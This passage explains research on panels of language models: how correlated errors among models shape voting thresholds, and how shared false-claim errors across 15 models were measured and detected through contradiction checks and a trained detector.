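The best member was identified on one half of the questions and scored on the other half, so it didn't win merely through luck on the questions used to score it. Choosing diverse models improved the vote, but not enough to match the best member.

As with the hirers, the best voting rule for a panel of models depends on how serious each kind of error is and how much the models' errors overlap. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. The fitted model predicted the loss from errors on new items and could be used to choose how many yes votes to require.

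### Detecting shared errors

When two models disagree, a person can look at the case again. When they agree on a mistake, nothing draws attention to it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this problem with 15 models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates of p₁ and p₂, the rate at which they both accept the same false claim is again the product of the two rates plus a term for the correlation:

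p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

This helps explain why pairing models from different families did little to reduce joint errors. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation was also lower across families, but joint errors were slightly more common.

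Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that models share some errors. They asked each model, in separate questions, whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and two models that accept both have accepted the same false claim. The check misses models that consistently say 61 is larger, because it detects only contradictions.

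In three of the test sets, half the claims were false. When a typical pair of models both accepted a claim from these sets, it was false between 8% and 37% of the time. The check could prove a rate of only 2% to 11%.

The researchers also trained a detector to pick out the shared errors among claims that both models accepted. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time. This fell to between 64% and 66% on kinds of claims it hadn't trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector worked as well when it read one model's internal activity as when it read both. A classifier trained simply to tell true claims from false ones did better, at 90% on familiar kinds of claims.
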